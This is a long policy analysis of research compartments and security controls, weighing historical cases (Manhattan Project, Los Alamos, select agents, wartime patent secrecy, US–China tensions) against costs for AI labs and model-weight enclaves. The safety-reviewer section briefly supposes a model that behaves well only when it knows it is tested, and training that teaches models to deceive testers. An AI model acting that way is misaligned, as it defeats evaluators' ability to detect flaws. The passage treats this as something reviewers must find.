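The supply of bomb material makes Szilard's figure hard to believe. Lewis (2021) explains in *Trinity by the Numbers* that the project was likely to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945. Better conversations among physicists in 1943 would not have made the enrichment plants produce that uranium a year and a half sooner. Szilard's figure could be right only if most of the delay came before Groves took charge in September 1942, while officials were still deciding whether to build the plants. In that case,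 the delay came more from a slow start than from Groves's compartments.

Goldberg (1995) helps weigh the two men's claims by arguing in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. If so, a rule that slows scientists delays the whole project only when everyone else is waiting for them, and for much of the war the scientists were also waiting for the factories.

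The Manhattan Project's success doesn't show that a research laboratory can work under strict compartments. Groves relaxed his rule at Los Alamos, where strict compartments would probably have done the most harm.

An AI company has an equivalent of the factories, because training runs need computing clusters that take years to build. If researchers mostly wait for computing time, slower conversations may not delay their work much. But compartments can waste computing time, since a team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them.

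### What Feynman's operators did once they knew

The best-known story against compartments comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave about thirty years after the war. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to simulate an implosion. Most of the operators were young soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman recalled that the group solved three problems in nine months, then nine in the next three months after Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of the work.

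The figures are fairly well supported. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, found that the group had been completing less than one simulation a month, then completed 12 between April and July 1945. He dates Feynman's explanation to about March, when the group finished none. Archer relied partly on a collection of veterans' reminiscences that includes Feynman's, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

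The cause is harder to establish. Feynman had taken over in January from Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had become fascinated with the machines and stopped supervising anyone. The group had also started using faster multiplying machines in November 1944. Those changes can't be the whole explanation, because both were in place during the empty month of March.

Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different color for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. Output rose ninefold, from three problems in nine months to nine problems in three months. Running three at once can account for at most a threefold gain, so other changes must account for at least another threefold. But Lewis credits the operators with the colored cards and places the idea after Feynman's explanation, so knowing the purpose of the work may also have contributed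 to the gain from running problems together.

A later trick shows more clearly how understanding could help. Shortly before the first bomb test, the group had about a month to finish an urgent problem. The operators had been going back and repeating work whenever a machine made an error. They noticed that an error spread only to neighboring cards in each cycle, so they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake while the full deck kept moving, then put the corrected cards back.

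Los Alamos also employed people, most of them women, who did calculations on desk machines. Lewis points out that nobody told them what the work was for. Yet when Feynman raced them against the IBM machines in 1944, they kept up for about two days, until they got tired. Their supervisors had already broken each calculation into simple steps, so knowing the purpose might have added little to their speed. Knowing the purpose probably matters most for people who are free to change how they do the work, as nearly everyone in AI research is.

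Feynman's stories need some discounting. Wellerstein (2014), in *Feynman and the Bomb*, quotes the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who said that Feynman spent a great deal of effort "generating anecdotes about himself" in which he came out looking clever. The numbers here have outside support, but the claim that telling the operators was all it took depends mainly on Feynman's own account.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

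In Feynman's other story, compartments nearly killed people at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Los Alamos had been sending the plant instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in its samples, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see the plant, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. He saw workers wheeling a large tank of green liquid, which was uranium dissolved in water, and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to, and Segrè asked whether it would explode.

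Feynman said that the Army didn't know about the danger either, though people often retell this as a story about officers who hid it from workers. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so that a much smaller amount can start a deadly chain reaction.

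Wellerstein, summarizing archival work by the historian Peter Galison, confirms the danger and Feynman's part in dealing with it. Feynman calculated that 350 grams of half-enriched uranium in water could be dangerous without cadmium or another neutron absorber. He went on advising the plant's engineers until September 1945. The conversations in the story have no similar archival support.

Feynman recalled finding on his visit that Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two piles could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone. Workers in both rooms could have followed every rule they had and still caused an accident.

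An officer told Feynman to give the plant safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had coached him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood how the danger worked. A colonel agreed. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and started redesigning the plant.

A need-to-know rule works only if someone knows what each person needs to know, and at Oak Ridge nobody in charge did. But telling the engineers what they needed revealed much less than the whole secret, because they had to learn how neutrons behave but didn't need to know how to build a bomb.

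### RAND's five levels for know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the main principle for protecting algorithmic insights. They list 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six they added include approaching former employees, drawing out details in friendly conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Compartments reduce how many people are worth approaching and how much each can give away, though they don't prevent any of these six methods.

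The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the five grades of attacker in RAND's security scale for model weights, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In an example of how the levels work, a fictional Dr. Chen chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

| Level | Main additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
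|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary good practice, such as strong logins, encryption and network monitoring | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files |
| ISL2 | Informal need to know, access by role, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks, and the other team's leader shares a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, behavior monitoring, no personal devices for research | She gets a cleaned-up summary through a logged channel, and the first transfer raises an alert |
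| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, two-person access, strict rules on foreign travel, duty to report relationships | Two people approve the summary, and a marker ties her copy to her |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, nobody in two top compartments, travel bans, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office passes on her request and two people carry the answer over on a storage device |

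From ISL4 up, an intruder who controlled every server in Dr. Chen's compartment would learn nothing about the recipe beyond her summary, because the other team's data has its own encryption keys. The separate keys also limit someone like Engineer C, whose administrator rights over one compartment's machines would not give access to the others. At ISL5, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit an insider or break in separately for each compartment.

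Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how long Dr. Chen waits at each level or how often the summary leaves out something she needed. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details matter to a team whose work they may not know, as the Army had to guess what Oak Ridge needed. At ISL1, Dr. Chen could have read the recipe and noticed something she hadn't thought to ask about.

The levels come from expert judgment. Twenty specialists took part in a May 2025 workshop, half in San Francisco and half through written answers, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. Participants rated which attackers could carry out each attack and how well defenses would work, and the team adjusted the levels where the two sets of ratings didn't match. The participants included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in spying through people, but only one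 AI researcher and one person who worked on AI safety, so few of those judging the measures would have to do research under them.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and about the need for compartments. They split over measures that would badly hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks for a given organization. The team didn't try to settle that. People with intelligence backgrounds valued shielded and soundproofed rooms more than some cybersecurity specialists did.

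### The slowdown that cancels the benefit

Suppose all 400 researchers at the invented facility know all of its unpublished methods, worth $2 billion, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 33 percent, so the expected loss is about $660 million.

If the facility instead divides its methods into eight equally valuable compartments of 50 people, a leak somewhere is just as likely, but each compartment has only about a 5 percent chance of losing its secrets. The expected loss falls to about $100 million, a saving of roughly $560 million a year. If the facility's research is worth $5 billion a year, the compartments pay for themselves as long as they slow it by less than about 11 percent.

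The result depends heavily on how common leakers are. At one in 10,000, the saving is only about $70 million, and a slowdown of 1.4 percent cancels it. Disagreements about compartments may therefore be mostly about how common leakers are.

The benefit also shrinks when researchers need to work across boundaries. If everyone belongs to two of the eight compartments, 100 people know each secret, and its yearly chance of leaking rises from about 5 percent to 9.5 percent. With four compartments each, the chance is 18 percent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in a single top compartment is especially hard in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

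A compartment would leave Researcher A with less to give an official who threatened A's parents. It would also keep A from seeing work that might improve A's own.

### Shared code and closed buildings

OpenAI long kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job, according to five people cited by AsiaOne. Some staff had been warning top executives and the board about security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

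OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. In August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can restrict access to its most important secrets and still leave much useful know-how in shared files.

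The size of the shared repository used to offer some protection because an intruder could get lost in it, but AI agents can now search it quickly. An internal assistant with broad access to the code may also breach compartments by showing a researcher material from a project they aren't allowed to see. The simplest remedy is to give the assistant only the read access of the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban non-local AI coding assistants at ISL4.

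Companies are dividing their buildings too. Constantin relays the Financial Times's report that OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta's arrangement is closer to Los Alamos than to ISL5. It keeps most of the company out but, unless the lab is divided further inside, lets the researchers there talk to one another. Open discussion speeds up their work but, as at Los Alamos, one spy in the building may learn a lot.

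### Safety reviewers and the other side of the wall

Compartments particularly hinder people who look for dangers in AI systems, because the cause of a problem may lie in another team's work. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model behaves well only when it seems to know it is being tested. To find out why, the evaluator may need to know what the training rewarded, which data went into it and whether an earlier model did the same. Three teams may hold those answers, and each might see nothing alarming in its own part. Secrecy toward outsiders already reduces the number of people who could notice such a flaw, and compartments reduce it further inside the company.

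One option is to grant access by project. A safety reviewer could read one project's code, data and records during the review, but not change or copy them, and the system would log what they read. This should cover most routine reviews. It works less well when nobody knows which project contains the problem, because the reviewer has to choose which project to request before seeing its contents.

A facility can also clear a few reviewers for several compartments at once. The Manhattan Project benefited from people who moved between groups. In the fall of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised several military research centers, looked at small implosion experiments that had attracted little interest at Los Alamos. He argued that larger explosive charges could produce a bomb with less uranium or plutonium, according to Lewis, and the laboratory's leaders began to take the idea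 seriously. By the following summer they had learned that their other design would not work with plutonium, and the laboratory depended on implosion. Feynman remembered a smaller case from Chicago, where he went from group to group collecting problems. His suggestion helped a colleague solve in half an hour a problem the group had worked on for three months.

A few such reviewers add only modest risk. At the invented facility, adding ten people who could see all eight compartments would raise each secret's yearly chance of leaking from about 4.9 to 5.8 percent. A foreign service would find these ten people especially attractive, but even if each were ten times as likely to leak as an ordinary researcher, the chance would be about 14 percent, less than half of the 33 percent without compartments. The facility could also vet ten people far more deeply than it could vet 400.

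ISL5 would prevent safety reviewers from working across the most sensitive compartments, because nobody may belong to two top compartments at once and people who move between them may face a cooling-off period. Reviewers would then depend on summaries written by the teams they were reviewing. Those summaries could omit important details, either because a team is under pressure to finish a model or because it doesn't realize the details matter. A facility that adopted ISL5 would probably need a written exception for safety reviewers.

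Visitor B is unlikely to get that exception, because few companies would show a foreign government's scientist every compartment. B could take a suspicious result to an inside reviewer, who would look for the cause and tell B as much as the facility allowed.

Some safety findings can be shared outside a compartment without revealing its secret. A reviewer who learns that a kind of reward teaches models to deceive their testers could warn every team that trains models without describing the training recipe where the problem appeared. Sometimes the warning won't make sense without the recipe, and an executive will have to decide whether to open the compartment. Feynman got his answer in five minutes partly because Oppenheimer had authorized him to refuse responsibility for the plant. A safety reviewer would need similar authority to withhold approval of a model.

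## What security controls have cost science

Compartments were worth having at the invented facility if they slowed research by less than about 11 percent. No AI company has published a measurement of that slowdown. Other fields have had security controls for much longer, and auditors and economists have tried to estimate the losses they cause. The estimates vary in quality, mostly because it is hard to find comparable scientists who worked without the controls.

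### The weapons laboratories after 1999

In June 1999, while Wen Ho Lee was under suspicion, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board led by former senator Warren Rudman published *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*. The panel blamed the Energy Department's bureaucracy for years of poor security at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. That autumn Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, to run the laboratories.

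The department also revised its order on foreign visitors and told staff which unclassified conversations might count as exports. Congress required a background review before anyone from a "sensitive" country, meaning one that posed a proliferation or security risk, could enter the closed parts of a laboratory. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center also listed the new polygraph screening and a freeze on automatic declassification, and argued that such measures threatened US security more than they helped it.

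A National Academies committee wrote *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) quickly, to influence the debate over security at the laboratories. The three laboratories had 6,398 foreign visitors and longer-term guests in 1998, about 1,824 of them from sensitive countries. The committee estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the laboratories' work was unclassified. The Department of Energy's laboratories together did only 1 or 2 percent of the world's research, so they depended on discoveries made elsewhere. The committee warned that most leading researchers would find life "behind the fence" unattractive. It knew of no study of the recent espionage that had traced a loss of classified information to scientific exchanges with foreigners.

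These are reasons to expect a cost, but the committee didn't try to measure it. The committee also had not seen the classified assessments as a group, so it couldn't judge how much risk the exchanges had posed. In 2002 a commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, warned that the department's practices could harm both its science and its security. That warning was also based on the judgment of experienced people, not on a count of lost researchers.

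There is even less evidence on Asian scientists. In 2000 some Asian American academic groups, angry about the treatment of Lee, urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories, but that doesn't show how many scientists joined the boycott. Several of the department's laboratories, such as Fermilab near Chicago, did only unclassified research and expected to escape most of the new rules. If applications from Asian scientists had dropped at Los Alamos and held steady at Fermilab, the controls or the Lee case would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

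### Two disks that never existed

On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work at the laboratory. In the weeks before, a laser had partly blinded an undergraduate, and staff had reported two classified computer disks missing. The following January, the Energy Department concluded that the disks had never existed. Staff had only recorded bar codes for them, and an FBI investigation supported this, according to the Associated Press's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The laboratory might have discovered the mistake quickly, but two employees had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. SecurityInfoWatch reported that both lost their jobs.

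Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while the NNSA estimated no more than $370 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, accepted neither figure as accurate. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains why they differ. The laboratory multiplied each unit's daily labor costs by the share of its activities in each risk category and the time they stayed closed, and it left out most support costs. The NNSA included support costs and treated a whole unit as closed until its last activity resumed, although most people were back at work by then. Nobody had set up accounting codes for the hours staff spent on safety reviews and retraining, so nobody could calculate the true cost afterward. The laboratory's budget was roughly $2.2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal about three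 weeks and two months of its spending.

Part of the cost came from the laser accident and a wider pattern of safety lapses, which GAO didn't separate from the cost of the missing disks. The spending also improved security somewhat. Staff destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. They also found more than 400 safety and security problems that they had to fix before restarting work.

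Many programs postponed milestones, but the nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date. Program managers reported that almost all programs had caught up by the end of September 2005, though they had some incentive to say so. The weapons scientists caught up partly by leaving themselves less time to analyze test results.

The shutdown was expensive largely because it was so broad. Of the laboratory's 384 activities, officials rated 341 as low risk, including administration and unclassified computer work, and most of these stayed closed for up to a month. Only 18 were in the most hazardous category, which covered work with nuclear materials and classified disks. If the director could have closed only those 18 and trusted the records for everything else, most of the staff could have kept working. This false alarm was far more expensive than those in the monitoring example,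 which each took an investigator an afternoon, because the laboratory could not quickly prove what it owned.

### Papers per million dollars

After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the fall of 2001, Congress tightened the controls on "select agents", a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Since 1996, laboratories had followed rules on transferring these agents. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes how the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002 went further. The PATRIOT Act barred certain people from access, including most nationals of countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. The 2002 law added registration and FBI checks. The package also included physical security.

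The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax spores. He died before prosecutors could charge him. Because he was born in Ohio, a rule restricting access by nationality would not have excluded him.

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002 for anthrax and Ebola. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the security rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives their results.

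| Organism | Covered by the rules | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become two to five times as expensive. The new rules seem to have had a smaller effect than that, because research on *Klebsiella*, the comparison organism, became about one and a half times as expensive without any new rules. Dividing by that figure leaves roughly a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

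Even the smaller numbers probably overstate the effect of the rules. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, but the ratio of papers to funding fell because funding rose much faster. Grants take years to produce papers, so a sudden increase in funding lowers the ratio for a while regardless of security rules. The new money may also have gone into vaccines and secure buildings, which yield fewer papers than basic biology. *Pathogen Security* notes that Dias and colleagues didn't account for changes in the kind of research, and that they acknowledged how soft their data were. Laboratories clearly paid something for the controls, but this study doesn't show whether it was a tenth of the budget or most of it.

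### Inventions locked up during the war

Better evidence on secrecy comes from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25. For computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached between a quarter and a third. An inventor who received an order could not publish, obtain the patent or appeal. On November 30, 1945, the office canceled nearly all the orders.

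Because of the mass cancellation, an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months. The economist Daniel Gross used this difference to measure the effect of secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). He compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and year, then checked whether the gap was larger for inventions that had stayed secret longer. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which remained secret after the war.

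Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to open patents. Patent examiners supplied most citations in that period, so a citation is a sign that somebody later invented something closely related. The difference was concentrated in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. Gross infers that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, but did not lose the original ideas for good.

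Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Companies with a large share of secret patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and this lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small firms and firms without government research contracts. Gross also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms. Terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from open patents.

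Patents held by the government's research contractors showed no loss of follow-on invention, possibly because contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to suppliers they trusted. They also had a government customer who wanted the work to continue, so permission to share can't be the whole explanation.

The study has two main weaknesses. The Patent Office recorded citations only from February 1947, so the study misses any follow-on work that reached the office earlier. And a company that stops patenting may still be inventing and relying on trade secrets. Gross thinks research did decline, because large companies, which could have switched to trade secrets more easily, changed least.

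Gross also tested whether the orders worked. He listed words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and looked for them in other patents and in books. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from open patents, and then their use jumped. The orders did keep the inventions out of public view, but word counts can't show whether German or Soviet intelligence had them anyway.

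### US-China tension and American laboratories

The largest body of evidence concerns US relations with China after 2016. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 known cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 percent of the cases concerned China. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to early 2022, and many of its prosecutions collapsed.

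Economists have mostly studied these events using difference in differences, a method that tracks a group the events should have affected and a similar group they should not have affected. If the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, a gap that opens afterward is an estimate of the effect.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studies life scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more broadly and looks at grants as well as papers. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs that academics posted online to follow students, including about 129,000 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measures how the US crackdown affected researchers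 in China.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with partners in China | 78,086 whose foreign partners were elsewhere | 2.1% fewer papers, about 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese partners | 13,685 matched scientists with other foreign partners | 17.5% less federal funding a year |
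| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and US-based researchers | A separate control group for each outcome | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate, 4% less likely to stay afterward, 8–11% less productive |
| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans | Researchers in China who had worked closely with Europeans | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |

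Part of the 10 percent drop in citations that Jia and colleagues found may come from lost Chinese readers rather than worse science. Because the number of papers fell much less than citations did, they concluded that the affected scientists' work had become less influential. But Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, and American scientists with collaborators in China probably had more Chinese readers than most.

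The affected group in the life sciences study was also more productive from the start, publishing 5.9 papers a year compared with 3.0 for the other group. Jia and colleagues adjusted for this, and reweighting the groups to match gave nearly the same result. The pandemic is harder to account for because China's border closure would have hurt researchers with Chinese partners whatever the NIH did. But the gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic.

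The funding loss in Li and colleagues' study could mean that agencies rejected more applications or that scientists submitted fewer. A survey suggests the second explanation matters. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of these feared legal trouble over mistakes on disclosure forms. Among all respondents, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened researchers were probably more likely to answer, which would make the true shares lower.

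Some scientists protected themselves by changing subjects. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the government arrested in January 2021 and cleared a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that scientists who switched had no significant loss of federal funding relative to the comparison group. But switching did not protect scientists of Asian descent, early-career scientists or those in the most sensitive fields. By the end of 2021, about 8 percent of the affected scientists had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. Some of those who stopped may have joined companies that don't publish.

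Flynn and colleagues examined whether official measures or the general mood caused the damage. Many of the effects began around 2016, before most of the formal measures. They also reached ethnically Chinese people from third countries, and people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, who are probably Americans. Chinese applications and enrollments fell further in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no rise in student visa refusals that would explain the drop. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people stayed away because they expected hostility. If they are right, a rule that affects only a few people can deter many others. Their finding also means that the whole 15 percent cannot be attributed to security controls, since a hostile election campaign would have driven some students away even without them.

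### Lost collaboration as cost or success

Some studies treat a fall in joint research with China as damage, while others treat it as the purpose of the policy. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, reports that technical collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and treats the decline as a sign that the policies are having an effect.

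Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, questions whether security controls reached the fields they were meant for. The share of Chinese papers with at least one foreign co-author declined in every field after 2018, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science and materials science, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as dentistry and psychology. Much of the decline occurred because China's domestic output grew faster than its joint work.

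ASPI and Wagner can both be right, because ASPI looked at partnerships with Americans and Wagner at partnerships with anyone. If a Chinese engineer replaced a partner in Michigan with one in Munich, that would count as a success by ASPI's measure and as no change by Wagner's. Wagner acknowledges that her data can't separate the effects of policy from those of other events after 2018. She also found that Chinese computer science papers used fewer security-sensitive words after 2018, while papers worldwide used more. That result is preliminary, but it suggests that some researchers kept doing the same work under blander titles.

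International collaboration in American medical research as a whole declined modestly. According to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*, the share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author fell from 34.1 percent in 2018 to 31.9 percent in 2023.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 and would have published about 72,000 if joint work with Americans had not declined. Supporters of a crackdown who want to slow a rival could count that as a benefit, but the effect on each affected researcher was about as large on the American side, and Aghion and colleagues expect China's output to keep rising. China lost partners for open research, and the study contains no information about secrets.

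### Where AI researchers went

In 2019 Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI center at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced he was returning to China. He later led an AI institute at Peking University. Chinese social media users thanked Donald Trump for sending people like him home. To find out how common such moves were, Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who moved from the United States to China.

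By 2018, about four to five times as many junior researchers were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010, and by 2021, five to six times as many outside the life sciences. Most of that rise came before the China Initiative, as China built up its universities and offered good jobs. The figures count people, not rates, so they would have risen anyway as more Chinese scientists went abroad. Xie and colleagues note that returnees remain a very small share of Chinese American scientists.

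*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) comes closer to AI, with data on 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. Nearly half had seven years of experience or less, which the paper takes as a sign that tension had driven out older colleagues. It also reports that the group had been growing by about 10 percent a year. At that rate, about 49 percent would have joined within the past seven years even if nobody had left. The data cover only current professors, so they don't show who left.

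The best-known number for AI companies in 2025 and 2026 comes from a New York Times story that other papers carried in October 2026. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China "made the opposite journey". The wording is ambiguous, but it most likely compares Chinese people working in America with foreigners who had gone to work in China. If so, the number measures where researchers are, not which way they are moving.

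The ratio of Chinese AI researchers in the United States to American ones in China can stay high while more Chinese researchers leave the United States than arrive. Suppose 3,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 Americans work in China. If 150 Chinese researchers arrive in the United States over the year and 250 go home, the country has a net loss of 100, and the ratio is still 29 to 1. The ratio shows that China attracts few foreigners, but not whether Chinese researchers have begun to leave American companies.

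The figure is even weaker evidence about causes. The story reports that the Trump administration had made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants. The main American change in 2025 was a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, which the administration defended mostly as a way to protect American jobs. A company that pays a researcher millions can absorb the fee more easily than a university or a small startup can. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models came too late to affect the 2025 figure. Separating the effects of visa policy from those of security rules would require data on who turned down offers and why, which companies have but don't publish.

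### The losses that controls prevented

None of these studies measured how many secrets the controls protected. Gross came closest by showing that secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view. The studies of the China Initiative could not have measured this, because most of the academic cases concerned undisclosed grants and jobs, not theft.

A facility can still work out how much a control would have to reduce the risk of a leak to justify its cost. Suppose again that the facility's research is worth $5 billion a year and that a decisive leak would cost $20 billion. A control that slows research by 1 percent costs $50 million a year, so it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by 0.25 percentage points. A control that slows research by 10 percent would have to lower it by 2.5 points. Nobody has measured whether any control on scientists has that much effect, so supporters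 and opponents of a control can accept every number in this section and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

An AI company could adapt Gross's method to test whether its compartments work. It could list the distinctive techniques its staff invent, note which ones it compartmented, and record when each appears in a rival's papers or products. If the compartmented techniques take much longer to appear, the compartments are probably working. Rivals will rediscover some techniques independently, but this should happen at a similar rate in both groups if the techniques are equally hard to find. The company would therefore have to check that the compartmented techniques weren't harder to find in the first place.

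### What carries over to AI companies

The loss of federal grants matters least to AI companies, because they pay for their own research. Scientists who fear the government's disclosure forms may even prefer a company to a university. That advantage would shrink if companies gave everyone the SL5 Task Force's clearance-style questionnaire.

The effect on students probably reaches AI companies after a delay, because they recruit heavily from American doctoral programs. A 15 percent drop in entry and a 4 percent drop in staying leave about 18 percent fewer ethnically Chinese graduates in the US workforce. If they make up 38 percent of new AI researchers, as the conference figures suggest, the field loses about 7 percent of its recruits. The loss is likely smaller, because universities would give some of the empty places to other students and AI may attract people whom other sciences lose. A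 single company can't prevent this loss by treating its own staff well.

High pay can offset some unease among people already hired. If the 300 staff from a rival state each wanted $100,000 more a year to accept questions about their relatives, the hypothetical facility would pay $30 million a year, far less than the roughly $560 million that compartments might save it when leakers are common. Pay helps less with people who expect to be arrested, and the China Initiative was frightening because of its criminal investigations. Researcher A might accept a yearly interview with a security officer but still leave after seeing a colleague arrested.

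Citations and paper counts can't measure the cost of security controls at a company that publishes little. The company could lose a tenth of its output without any outside database showing it. Its managers would have to look at declined job offers, resignations, and how long similar projects take before and after a new rule.

Gross's results suggest that compulsory secrecy would hurt small AI companies most. A large developer already keeps its methods secret and can sell access to its models, whereas a startup may need to publish or show its work to attract investors. The finding on select agents is most relevant to people like B, since dangerous capability evaluations also rely on a small number of specialists. If strict federal rules made each evaluation even 50% more expensive, a company could afford it, but some universities and nonprofits would probably stop doing evaluations.

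Of these cases, the Los Alamos shutdown is the most relevant to AI companies. A company that can't account for a copy of its model weights may have to stop work until it can. At $5 billion a year, each week of lost research would cost the invented facility nearly $100 million. Los Alamos caught up within about a year because it was mostly working to its own deadlines, but an AI company's rivals would keep training models while it searched.

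## What technical controls can protect, and for how long

If a company's machines could not let a copy of the model weights out, the company would never have to stop work to search for a stolen copy. It could also worry less about whom it employs, because a foreign official would gain little by threatening the parents of an employee who can't take the weights. The SL5 Task Force's March draft is the most detailed public plan for such machines. It uses sensitivity levels to determine whom to trust, and a network design that limits what even trusted people can take out.

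### The network and its enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues describe an outer network with isolated enclaves inside it. Staff develop models on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Encrypted lines can join several sites, including an office in San Francisco. Staff can access the network only from hardened rooms where phones and other wireless devices are not allowed.

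The enclaves hold the weights of the models that the company most wants to protect. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only programs that reviewers have tested and cryptographically signed. Two people must approve any critical operation. Hardware limits how much data can leave per second, so the weights can't get out quickly even if nobody notices the attempt. Copies too large for the outgoing line, such as those for another site, have to travel on encrypted drives. Training a single model across several sites may therefore be impossible.

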